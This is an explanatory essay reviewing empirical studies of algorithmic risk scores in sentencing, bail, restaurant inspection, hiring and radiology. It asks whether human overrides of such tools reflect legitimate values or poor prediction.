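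### Why neither incarceration nor reoffending fell

Stevenson and Doleac measured the tool's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after Virginia introduced it. The share of eligible defendants who went to jail or prison did not fall. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores, as the state intended, but they also gave longer sentences to people with high scores, apparently because they took the empty box as a warning. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which low-risk offenders served much less jail time. Both findings can be true if other offenders served more time.

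Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people reduced crime, which it should at least have done. In 2019 they estimated that new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. The appendix estimate is slightly smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of this disappointing result to judges' leniency towards young defendants, even though youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending. The tool's weak predictions must also have contributed. Its AUC was 0.58, against 0.5 for a coin flip, and a more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built with more data reached only 0.59. Judges who followed such a score exactly would still have imprisoned many people who would not have reoffended.

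### What strict compliance would have done

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. Virginia recommended diversion for low-risk defendants, but for someone facing prison this could mean either probation or a shorter jail term, and the result depends on which meaning is used. The table shows the change in the share of defendants incarcerated, in percentage points. The last two columns compare groups, so a positive number means the first group fared worse relative to the second.

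| What judges do | All eligible defendants | Young relative to older | Black relative to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they actually did | No detectable change | +4 | No detectable change |
| Give every low-risk defendant a sentence without jail | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| Do the same, but give 12 months in jail to those facing prison | −7 | +8 | 0 |

The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), summarises this as a trade-off between less incarceration and longer sentences for young people. But the figures for young people are relative to those for older defendants. About a quarter of eligible defendants were under 23, so the second row implies that incarceration would still have fallen among them, by roughly 10 percentage points, compared with more than 20 among everyone else.

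That simulation leaves the sentences of higher-risk defendants as the judges set them, including any leniency toward the young. The 2019 version removed this leniency by basing the sentence of everyone above the cutoff only on the score and the guidelines. The gap in incarceration between young and older defendants then grew by 15 points, and young people's sentences grew by about 45% relative to older people's. Virginia's tool did not call for this change, since it made no recommendation for people above the cutoff. The large disadvantage to the young therefore comes mostly from ending leniency for high-risk defendants. A state could keep that leniency and still require judges to divert low-risk defendants.

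### Is leniency to the young defensible?

The argument for treating young offenders leniently is that they are less to blame for what they do. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) trace this idea through American law in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*. In 2005 the Supreme Court relied on it to abolish the death penalty for crimes committed by juveniles, and in 2012 to abolish mandatory life sentences without parole for them. The Court set the cutoff at 18, but several states have laws that favour offenders up to 21 or 25. Stevenson and Slobogin call youth a double-edged sword because impulsiveness and a wish to please friends make a 20-year-old both less blameworthy and more likely to reoffend.

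One argument against leniency for young offenders is that a burglary is just as bad for the victim if the burglar is 20. Another is that if a court's main aim is to prevent crime by locking people up, it should lock them up during the years when they commit the most. Leniency toward the young is also a less settled tradition than its defenders suggest. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies of age and sentence length. Older offenders received shorter sentences in 57% of the studies and longer ones in 40%, though the pattern was weaker in the studies with better controls.

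Leniency to the young seems defensible at sentencing, where what a defendant deserves is an accepted part of the decision. A judge can openly give reduced blame as her reason and apply it to every young defendant. She doesn't have to believe that the score is wrong, and she can accept that her leniency will lead to some additional crimes. The principle of reduced blame doesn't settle how many would be too many, which is a further value judgment.

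The same reasoning doesn't apply directly to bail, because a court may not punish someone before trial, so a defendant's reduced blame is not a reason to release him. A judge could instead argue that jail does more harm to a 19-year-old, who may lose his place at school or fall in with worse company. The judge would then weigh that harm against the risk, and evidence about what jail does to young people could show how large the harm is.

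Judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score, just as they gave young defendants shorter ones. Neither difference changed much when Stevenson and Doleac added their own risk score, which took race into account. But no accepted purpose of punishment supports a longer sentence because a defendant is Black. Some of the racial gap could reflect facts missing from the records, such as the quality of a defendant's lawyer, though having a worse lawyer would hardly justify a longer sentence. Albright found a similar pattern in bail decisions, where recommendations of leniency widened the gap between Black and White defendants with identical scores.

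A systematic departure from a score shows that people care about something else, but not whether they should. Taking away judges' discretion would not necessarily close the racial gap either. White defendants in Virginia were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence, partly because the score counted employment and marital status. As a result, Black defendants fare worse relative to White defendants in the simulation where every low-risk defendant avoids jail.

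### One threshold for every patient

In medicine, a software developer can decide how to weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy before the doctor sees the case. Software that reads mammograms typically calculates a probability of cancer. Its developer can show the doctor that number, or can build in a threshold so that the doctor sees only whether to recall the patient for a biopsy. The threshold is simpler to use, but it applies the same weighting to every woman screened.

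Suppose the developer sets the threshold at 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. A woman who has watched a relative die of a cancer found too late might consider it thirty times as bad, which gives her a threshold of about 3%. If the software puts her risk at 6%, it will recommend against a recall that she would want, and neither she nor her doctor will see the 6%. Another woman, who dreads the biopsy and any surgery that might follow, might have a threshold of 20%. At a risk of 15%, she would get a recall that her values don't support.

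The objection to a built-in threshold is that it takes these choices away from the patient, who has the best claim to make them because she suffers from either error. The developer has never met her and is not harmed by a wrong result. A radiologist who reads the scan without asking what the patient wants also takes the choices away from her, so putting a human in charge is not enough to solve the problem. The doctor needs to see the probability and learn the patient's values, or the software needs a threshold that the patient can change.

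Asking patients is difficult because many have never heard of overdiagnosis, which is finding a cancer that would never have harmed them, and some will have no view about how to weigh it. Software therefore still needs a sensible default. A single figure such as 6% can also look more precise than it is if the developer trained the algorithm on few or unrepresentative patients, and a range would then better reflect the uncertainty. These difficulties are reasons to explain the choice carefully and let patients reject the default, but they don't give the developer a right to decide for everyone.

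The argument is weaker for bail, where a false negative may harm a stranger, so the defendant's own values cannot settle the threshold.

### Inspectors who overruled the list

Organisations often let employees depart from an algorithm, reasoning that employees understand goals it ignores. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues examined this practice in a large American city's restaurant inspection department. The department mainly wanted to find the restaurants that posed the greatest risk to public health, but it also wanted inspectors to avoid long journeys and catch up on overdue visits.

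For eight weeks in early 2016, inspectors ranked the restaurants in their area in the order they intended to visit them. The city added restaurants that two algorithms ranked highly. One algorithm used only the average number of past violations, and the other also used data from the review site Yelp. Inspectors received a single list of all these restaurants in random order and were told to work down it. The city did not tell them that an algorithm had chosen some of the restaurants.

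Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violations, with serious violations counting for more. Those that either algorithm chose averaged about 5 more. Yet inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, and fewer than 30% of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked that high.

When asked afterwards why they had departed from the algorithms' lists, inspectors most often said that the lists ignored distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that an unvisited restaurant on the lists was often closer than the one an inspector went to next. The inspectors' choices were also not significantly more overdue for a visit, and inspectors showed no clear tendency to choose places with more serious violations or more popular restaurants. Glaeser and colleagues suspect that the inspectors relied on rules of thumb about which places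 were dirty. The restaurants they chose had been in business for 7.3 years on average, for instance, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' choices.

The comparison is imperfect because inspectors reached only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and no one knows how many violations the rest had. The city also asked inspectors to rank restaurants in the order they planned to visit them, not by expected violations, so the rankings may already have reflected other goals. Inspectors could also have cared about something that Glaeser and colleagues didn't measure. But the department's known secondary goals don't explain what the inspectors did, and the reason they gave most often doesn't fit the record of where they went. A manager who defends discretion by citing omitted payoffs should check whether employees' choices serve them.

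### Building the value of trying someone new into the score

If an organisation can specify in advance a payoff that its algorithm omits, it can add that payoff to the algorithm. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) does this for recruitment. A conventional hiring algorithm is trained on past applicants and favours people who resemble those who succeeded. It ignores what the firm would learn by interviewing someone unfamiliar, so it can keep passing over a group of good applicants because its data include too few of them to show that they are good.

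Li, Raymond and Bergman built a hiring algorithm that raises an applicant's score when its estimate is uncertain. Suppose it estimates that one applicant has a 30% chance of being worth hiring, with a plausible range of 28% to 32%, and that another from a less familiar background has a 25% chance, with a range of 10% to 40%. A conventional algorithm would choose the first, while one that ranks people by the top of the range would choose the second and use the result to improve its estimates for similar applicants. As data on them accumulates, the range narrows and the bonus for uncertainty shrinks.

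They tested the method on records of applicants for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The candidates it selected for interview were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters had selected, and they were a more diverse group. A conventional algorithm also improved on the recruiters' hiring rate, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Being hired is an imperfect measure of quality because it depends on the company's interviewers and doesn't show how well people later did the job.

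The bonus is for uncertainty, not group membership, so diversity increased because the company lacked experience with certain applicants. Someone had to decide that learning about such applicants was worth an occasional wasted interview, and how large the bonus should be. The formula included that value judgment before any recruiter saw a score, so a recruiter who then favoured unfamiliar applicants for the same reason would count the benefit twice.

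## When people override an algorithm, are they applying values or predicting badly?

When a judge overrides a risk tool, her order doesn't show whether she disagreed with its prediction or weighed the errors differently from its designers. Asking her may not help much, since people can be wrong about their own reasons, as the restaurant inspectors who blamed long journeys probably were.

Researchers have searched thousands of decisions for patterns that no plausible set of values could produce. If a judge regularly jails people who are safer than the ones she releases, her strictness or leniency can't fully explain her decisions.

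### Missing outcomes and missing goals

To find such a pattern, a researcher needs to know how risky the jailed defendants were. Court records show whether released defendants returned to court, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Researchers call this gap *selective labels* because the data contain outcomes only for the defendants the judge selected for release.

Jailed defendants may be riskier than released defendants with the same record, because judges can see things the record leaves out. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example in which judges never release young defendants with a certain gang tattoo, a strong sign of risk that the records don't mention. A researcher who assumed that the jailed young defendants were as safe as the released ones would underestimate their risk, so an algorithm that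 released them all would look better than it is.

Whether judges do worse than an algorithm can depend heavily on what is assumed about the missing outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared bail judges with an algorithm under two extreme assumptions: that none of the jailed defendants would have broken the rules if released, and that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

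The other obstacle is omitted payoffs, meaning that a judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing a goal the researcher hasn't measured. Kleinberg and colleagues say it would be foolish to conclude that an algorithm could improve sentencing just because it predicts reoffending better than judges do, since a sentence also serves purposes such as retribution and deterrence. They chose to study bail because the law gives judges a much narrower task in bail decisions.

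Some overrides come from errors or gaps in the data rather than from values or bad predictions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined judges' written justifications for a set of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, and traced the cases to errors in the forms, crimes in other counties that the database lacked, and details that only the judge had, usually from the hearing. One judge granted a personal bond partly because of time the defendant had spent in custody elsewhere. Someone with only the county's data could have mistaken any of these decisions for an error or an act of mercy.

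### What a stable threshold rules out

A judge who applies a single risk threshold jails everyone whose risk is above it. If her threshold is a 20% risk of missing court and a colleague's is 40%, she will jail everyone he would, plus those whose risk is between 20% and 40%. Neither would release a man with a 50% risk while jailing another with a 10% risk.

Suppose a judge releases a man who has a 50% risk of missing court and jails another whose risk is 10%. She must have misjudged at least one of the risks or set a different threshold for jailing each man, at least 50% for the first and at most 10% for the second. If only wrong decisions do harm, those thresholds treat a missed court date as no worse than a needless jailing in the first case, and as at least nine times as bad in the second. She would need some difference between the men that could justify this, such as the first being the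 only parent of small children and the second having no dependants.

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that a judge's decisions are always consistent with accurate predictions if every recorded fact about a defendant may affect how much she minds each error, and if she may have useful information that the records lack. Any test for prediction mistakes therefore has to assume that some facts affect only her estimate of the risk. For instance, a test might assume that a previous missed court date can make her think another is likely, but can't make her care less about jailing the defendant needlessly.

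Rambachan suggests that a researcher can choose these facts by following earlier studies, by following legal or social rules about what ought to count, or by trying several lists to see whether the result changes. A drawback of following the law is that if a judge shows mercy for a reason the law forbids, the test will count her mercy as a prediction mistake.

### Bail in New York City

Kleinberg and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants who faced a release decision in New York City after an arrest between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would miss court, using age, the current charge and criminal record.

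Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those they released missed court. This might only mean that judges had a very high threshold for jailing anyone. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges. The two groups see similar defendants because which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day.

The researchers divided judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group jailed 6.6 percentage points more. If the second group had applied a lower threshold to the algorithm's ranking, all the extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third did, and the others came from across the whole range of risk, including people the algorithm rated very safe.

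This comparison largely avoids the problem of selective labels, because the additional people to jail are chosen from those the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known. The second group's extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Detaining the same number of people, starting with those at highest predicted risk, would have reduced them by 20.1%.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a system in which the algorithm made every decision. At the judges' release rate, it would have reduced missed court dates by 24.7%, or it could have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. These figures are less certain because the simulation releases some people whom judges jailed. In the worst case, where everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, the gains shrink to about 14% fewer missed dates or 19% fewer people in jail.

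The researchers then checked whether judges might have been pursuing other goals.

| What judges might also care about | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New crimes | Count rearrests when the algorithm ranks people only by their risk of missing court | 11% fewer rearrests, and 15% fewer for violent crimes |
| Racial equity | Stop the algorithm from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than judges did | Almost no loss of the gain |
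| Limited space in jail | Hold the release rate to the judges' rate in each three-month period | Similar gains |
| Anything else, such as jobs and families | See whether judges in a 1981 Philadelphia experiment changed their decisions when given guidelines | They did |

The last check is the weakest. The New York data don't record whether defendants had jobs or children, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to test indirectly whether judges were taking such things into account. They reason that judges who were already weighing everything correctly would have ignored the Philadelphia guidelines. But judges may follow advice for other reasons, such as to protect themselves from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a lenient recommendation by itself made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases.

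Another result suggests that judges are inconsistent. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges, using no data on who missed court. It reproduced the judges' usual practice without the influence of anything missing from the records, such as a defendant's manner in court or the judge's mood. Jailing defendants in order of their predicted chance of being jailed by a judge would have matched the second group's 9.9% reduction with 4.7 percentage points of extra detention instead of 6.6. On average, the factors that made judges depart from their usual practice worsened their choices of whom to jail, if the only aim was to prevent missed court dates.

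Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges were reacting to noise. This is probably right for many cases, but mercy toward a defendant with a sick child would look the same as noise in the data. If the algorithm's ranking is correct, a lower threshold explains only about a third of the second group's extra detentions. Value judgments about individual defendants could explain some of the rest, but we can't tell from this study how many.

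### A test that lets judges have their own values

According to Rambachan, the comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues assumes that all judges have the same values and apply them equally to every defendant. Rambachan drops both assumptions and tests, for each judge separately, whether any values of a permitted kind, combined with any private information, could justify the judge's decisions.

An invented example shows how the test works. In the safest tenth of defendants, a strict judge jails 30 of every 100 people and releases 70, of whom 3 miss court. The most lenient judges see similar people but release 90 of every 100, of whom 5 miss court. No one knows whether the 10 they jail would have missed court, but even if all of them would have, the total would be 15 in every 100. Since 3 of the people the strict judge released missed court, at most 12 of the 30 detainees, or 40%, would have done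 so.

Now suppose she also releases some people in the riskiest tenth, and half of them miss court. Justifying all of those releases requires a threshold of at least 50%, but justifying all of the detentions in the safest tenth requires one no higher than 40%. Private information can't explain the conflict, because these rates already reflect how well she used it. She has made a *systematic prediction mistake*, unless she has a reason to apply different thresholds to the two groups.

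*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the city's 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig allowed different facts about a defendant to affect a judge's values. These included age, since a judge may be lenient to young defendants, as Virginia's judges were. The table shows how many judges failed the test after a correction for testing many judges at once.

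| Facts that may affect a judge's values | Judges who failed |
|---|---|
| None | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Race | 24% (6) |
| Race and age | 20% (5) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% (8) |

The rise to 32% is odd, because the test should be easier to pass when it allows judges more reasons for their decisions. It suggests that the exact figures depend on details such as how the test groups defendants. But at least a fifth of the judges failed in every version, and about half failed without the correction.

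The judges who failed the test treated safe and risky defendants too much alike. Their largest errors all involved the safest fifth or the riskiest fifth of defendants, and no judge failed when Rambachan and Ludwig tested only decisions about the people in between. That middle group is where one would most expect reasonable judges to disagree about values, since small differences in a threshold matter most for people close to it.

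The result also depends on which outcomes the researchers assume judges weigh separately. When they treated missing court and being rearrested as a single outcome, at least 64% of judges failed. When they assumed that judges might weigh missed court dates, non-violent arrests and violent arrests separately, the figure was again at least 20%. A researcher who assumes that a judge minds an arrest for shoplifting as much as one for robbery may mistake the judge's priorities for bad predictions.

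Values and private information could therefore explain every decision by 17 to 20 of the 25 judges. These judges may still have predicted badly, but the test can't show it. Among the judges who failed the test before the correction, Rambachan and Ludwig estimate that at least 24% to 31% of the median judge's decisions were mistakes that her values can't explain, depending on which facts could affect those values.

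Even these limits assume that no unrecorded fact affects a judge's values. Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example of such a fact. The problem arises if the same fact makes a defendant more likely to miss court and makes jailing them seem worse, as a lack of childcare might for a single mother. If judges knowingly release such women out of compassion, the test will wrongly classify those decisions as failures to notice the risk.

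### Overrides compared at equal release rates

The New York studies examine judges' decisions in general, but Angelova and colleagues study overrides directly. Their data cover 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's risk tool recommended release for 84% of defendants and detention for the rest. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

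The researchers compared how well judges and the tool predicted misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) at the same release rate, so that a judge's leniency wouldn't affect the comparison. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those people with the rate among the 80% whom the tool rated safest. A judge who followed the tool's ranking and differed only in how many people to release would have the same rate as the tool. A judge who could spot risks that the tool missed would have a lower rate.

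Angelova and colleagues dealt with selective labels by looking at judges who release nearly everyone with a score below a given level. These judges' cases show how such people behave when released. The researchers extended the trend across stricter and more lenient judges to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score were released.

They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is less precise than the 90% figure, with a standard error of 14 points rather than 6, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges.

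Differences in leniency can't explain all these overrides. A judge who differed from the tool only in leniency would override it in one direction, always jailing more people or always releasing more. The strictest judges released just over 70% of defendants and the tool 84%, so leniency would lead even them to override it in no more than about 14% of cases. On average, judges overrode it in 18% of cases. Leniency can therefore account for at most about three-quarters of overrides, and probably far fewer, because judges released 83% of defendants overall, close to the tool's rate.

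Comparing release rates does not account for values that vary from one defendant to another. Suppose a judge releases a high-risk defendant because the man cares for his disabled father, and jails a lower-risk man whom nobody depends on. Her release rate stays the same, but the misconduct rate among the defendants she releases rises, so she looks like a bad predictor even if she estimated both risks perfectly.

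Angelova and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their results were similar within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller racial gaps, so the worse predictors were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness. A judge could still have been acting on something these checks didn't cover.

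However, these judges had less chance than most to learn about a defendant's life. They generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The report includes the charges, the person's address and any concerns noted by a pretrial officer. It may show that someone is homeless, but a judge would often not know about a disabled father.

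Judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, and they are explicitly instructed not to pursue other goals. By that legal standard, values that vary between defendants justify none of the overrides, and 90% of judges did the assigned task worse than the tool. But judges may have considered factors such as a defendant's family despite the rule. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges did pursue forbidden goals, bad predictions might not be the only reason for the judges' results. Their data can't show what share of overrides such goals explain.

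### Signs of bad prediction, and of self-protection

The judges' errors give some evidence about their reasons. The worse judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little on the warning signs that officers had noted. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. These differences seem to reflect differences in predictive skill more than in values, although a judge might also see a mentally ill person's suffering in jail as a reason for release.

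The worse judges also became harsher after one of their defendants was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They jailed many more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct. They may have overestimated risk because a vivid case was on their minds, or they may have feared being blamed for another such crime.

Elections provide a clearer case of the second motive. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little. Elections don't make defendants more dangerous, so the most likely explanation is that judges had more to lose from a bad outcome. That is an omitted payoff, but few people would defend it as a value courts should want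 from judges. Overrides that bad prediction doesn't explain may therefore come from self-interest.

### Hiring managers and radiologists

The evidence on hiring is similar but harder to interpret. According to Angelova and colleagues, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who more often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. This counts against the idea that managers mostly override because they can spot talent. But unlike a bail judge, a manager may legitimately pursue many goals, such as building a team whose members work well together. We can't tell from how well each hire turned out what share of overrides served those goals.

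Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) tried to separate radiologists' skill from their thresholds for diagnosing a disease. Suppose two radiologists read scans from similar patients. If they differ only in that one has a lower threshold, she will diagnose the disease more often and miss fewer cases. If she diagnoses it more often but also misses more cases, her threshold can't explain the difference, and she must be worse at reading scans.

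The same reasoning applies to the bail judges. If they all predicted equally well, the more lenient ones would have released riskier people and should have had higher misconduct rates among the people they released. Angelova and colleagues found no such relationship. Judges with the same release rate also had quite different misconduct rates.

Rambachan notes that studies of diagnosis, including the one by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, typically assume that a doctor gives each type of error the same weight for every patient. This may be reasonable for someone who reads scans without meeting the patients. For a doctor who decides on treatment, the assumption would make attention to patients' wishes look like a lack of skill. A doctor who operates on a low-risk patient who is terrified of cancer, and waits with a higher-risk patient who dreads surgery, might be doing what both patients want. So a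 difference in threshold between doctors can reflect values, but these methods can't be used to measure what share of an individual doctor's departures from the algorithm are due to values.

### When the verdict depends on the cost ratio

A randomised trial can avoid some of these problems by comparing decisions made with and without a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses one such trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case, but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even.

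In the first year's 1,891 cases, the score made little difference to the judge's decisions. The judge released 74% of defendants on a signature bond when the score was available and 75% when it was not. A signature bond requires only a promise to return to court. There were hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom the tool rated risky.

Imai and colleagues also concluded that the tool's recommendations may be too severe unless a new crime is sufficiently worse than a needless detention. A judge who releases someone on a signature bond when the tool suggests cash bail could therefore be correcting the tool or making a mistake, depending on how much worse a new crime is. If it is not much worse, a judge could justify a general policy of such leniency even while agreeing with every score. Whether the lenient overrides in the trial were errors depends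 partly on values, so the trial puts no upper limit on the share of them that values could explain.

In New York, too, the comparison between judges and an algorithm depends on how one weighs missed court dates against detention. Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithm took over decisions from judges who made systematic mistakes. If it took over all their decisions, the worst-case result could be up to 25% worse than under the judges, depending on the weighting. If it took over only the extreme cases, where the mistakes occurred, the worst-case result was never worse and could be up to 20% better. So researchers can identify some bad overrides, but not all, without deciding how to weigh the two outcomes.

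### Extra information that changes no decision

People may also override an algorithm because they have information it lacks. But better information is useful only if it changes what they should do. Suppose a doctor should treat a disease only if its probability is above 83%. An algorithm estimates the probability at 30%, and a radiologist who sees a sign the algorithm didn't account for raises the estimate to 60%. Her prediction is much better, but the doctor still shouldn't treat the patient, because 60% is below the threshold.

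*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) measures how often this happens. It proves that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from keeping the algorithm's choice after learning what the person knows. The value is zero if nothing the person might say would move the probability across the decision threshold.

They tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions, which gives 25 combinations of reader and condition. For each combination, they estimated how the radiologist's reading would change an algorithm's probability, and whether that change would lead to a different action. They repeated the calculation with three cost ratios. The last column of the table covers the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the algorithm disagreed most.

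| Cost of a false negative relative to a false positive | Threshold | Strong disagreements that would not change the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 11% |
| Five times as bad | 17% | 28% |
| One-fifth as bad | 83% | 97% |

The radiologists, the images and the algorithm were the same in every row. When false positives and false negatives were equally bad, the radiologists' knowledge often mattered. When a false positive was five times as bad, their knowledge almost never mattered, and in 18 of the 25 combinations no reading would have changed the best action for any patient. A hospital therefore can't tell how useful its radiologists' extra knowledge is until it has decided how bad each error is.

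These estimates are limited because Shah and colleagues had no independent record of who was ill, so they treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth. They also held the relative weight of missed illnesses and false alarms fixed while the radiologist gave her opinion. If a doctor learns that a patient dreads surgery, the threshold for treatment changes but the probability of illness doesn't, and the method doesn't count that discovery in the doctor's favor.

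The results can nevertheless help to explain an override. Suppose the hospital has agreed to treat patients above a threshold of 83%, and a doctor treats one to whom the algorithm gives a probability of 30%. If nothing she could have seen on the scan would raise that probability above 60%, better information can't justify her choice. Either she has misread the evidence, or she is using a different threshold. In the 18 combinations where no reading could change the best action, one of these explanations would apply to every override.

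## Does showing a score change how people weigh the other considerations?

A risk score might change how a judge weighs the other considerations as well as her estimate of the risk. Suppose she would jail anyone above a 25% risk. Seeing a score might make her think more about crime and less about the defendant's job and children, so that her threshold falls to 15%. She would then be applying different values without having chosen to. People who want an algorithm to predict and a human to weigh the consequences usually assume that a score changes only the estimate of the risk and leaves the threshold the same.

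Comparing decisions made with and without a score can't show whether the score changed how people weigh the other considerations. A judge who jails more people after seeing scores may have started to care more about risk, or she may have learned that these defendants are riskier than she thought.

### An experiment that measured estimates and choices separately

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to separate the two effects. They recruited 2,140 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About half considered whether to release defendants before trial, and the rest considered whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Green and Chen told participants that risk was only one consideration. For example, jail takes away defendants'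 liberty, and the loans are meant to help people on low incomes. Half of the participants in each task saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk, in steps of 10%, with no suggested action.

Green and Chen needed to know how risky the participants thought each person was, but asking them would have drawn their attention to risk, which might have changed their decisions as much as the score did. So a quarter of the participants estimated risks instead of making decisions, for the same 300 defendants or 300 loan applicants. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each person to approximate what the other participants believed, with separate averages for participants who saw the score and those who didn't.

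The last two rows of the table follow from the curves that Green and Chen fitted to the decisions.

| | Bail, no score | Bail, with score | Loans, no score | Loans, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Share jailed or refused | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Chance of jail or refusal at an estimated risk of 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
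| Estimated risk at which jail or refusal becomes more likely than not | 46% | 45% | 69% | 52% |

In the loan task, the score made applicants look much safer, but participants refused about as many as before. Green and Chen interpret this as greater aversion to risk. By the cost formula, a threshold of 69% implies that a default is less than half as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid, and a threshold of 52% implies that it is almost as bad. (Few applicants had estimated risks that high, so these thresholds are extrapolations.) In Green and Chen's simulations, refusals would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only the estimates. Instead they rose to 23.2%, and the difference is the paper's headline figure of an 8.3% reduction in aid.

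In the bail task, showing the score hardly changed the threshold but made participants more sensitive to risk. Each additional 10 points of estimated risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Participants who saw scores therefore detained fewer of the safer defendants and more of the riskier ones. This change reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for White defendants but by only 3.0 points for Black defendants, whose estimated risks were higher on average. The racial gap in detention rates therefore grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

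Participants didn't seem to notice any change in how they decided. When asked afterwards, those who had seen scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

### Other explanations for the results

The deciders never stated their own estimates, so it is uncertain whether their values changed. In the loan task, only the participants who estimated risks earned a bonus for accuracy, so the deciders may have paid less attention to the score. If the deciders had ignored it completely, they would have refused about 22% of applicants, as before. Green and Chen would then have assumed that the deciders shared the estimators' lower risk estimates, and would have classified their unchanged decisions as a new aversion to risk. The deciders did not ignore the score completely, since refusals tended to fall further for applicants whose estimated risk fell further. But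 they may have partly ignored it, which could account for some of the 8.3 points.

Less disagreement about the facts could also explain part of the bail result. Without a score, one participant might put a defendant's risk at 20% and another at 60%, and the second might jail him. If the score brings both estimates closer to 30%, decisions will follow the average estimate more closely even though nobody's values have changed. The almost unchanged threshold fits this explanation. Green and Chen report that their data rule out some alternatives, such as participants becoming more confident in their estimates.

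The participants were also laypeople, and their decisions had no effect on real defendants or loan applicants. Green and Chen cite evidence that judges and financial professionals are prone to many of the same framing effects, but they accept that their results don't directly show how experts behave. An experienced judge may have firmer habits than a participant who had just learned about bail.

### Judges sentencing a richer and a poorer defendant

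*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports a larger effect in an experiment with 340 judges. Each judge sentenced one fictional drug offender to probation, jail or prison. In some versions of the case he was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in others he was a computer technician with a degree. Some judges also received risk assessment information, which was the same for both men.

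Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the chances that a judge would send each man to jail or prison.

| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Richer | 59.5% | 44.4% |

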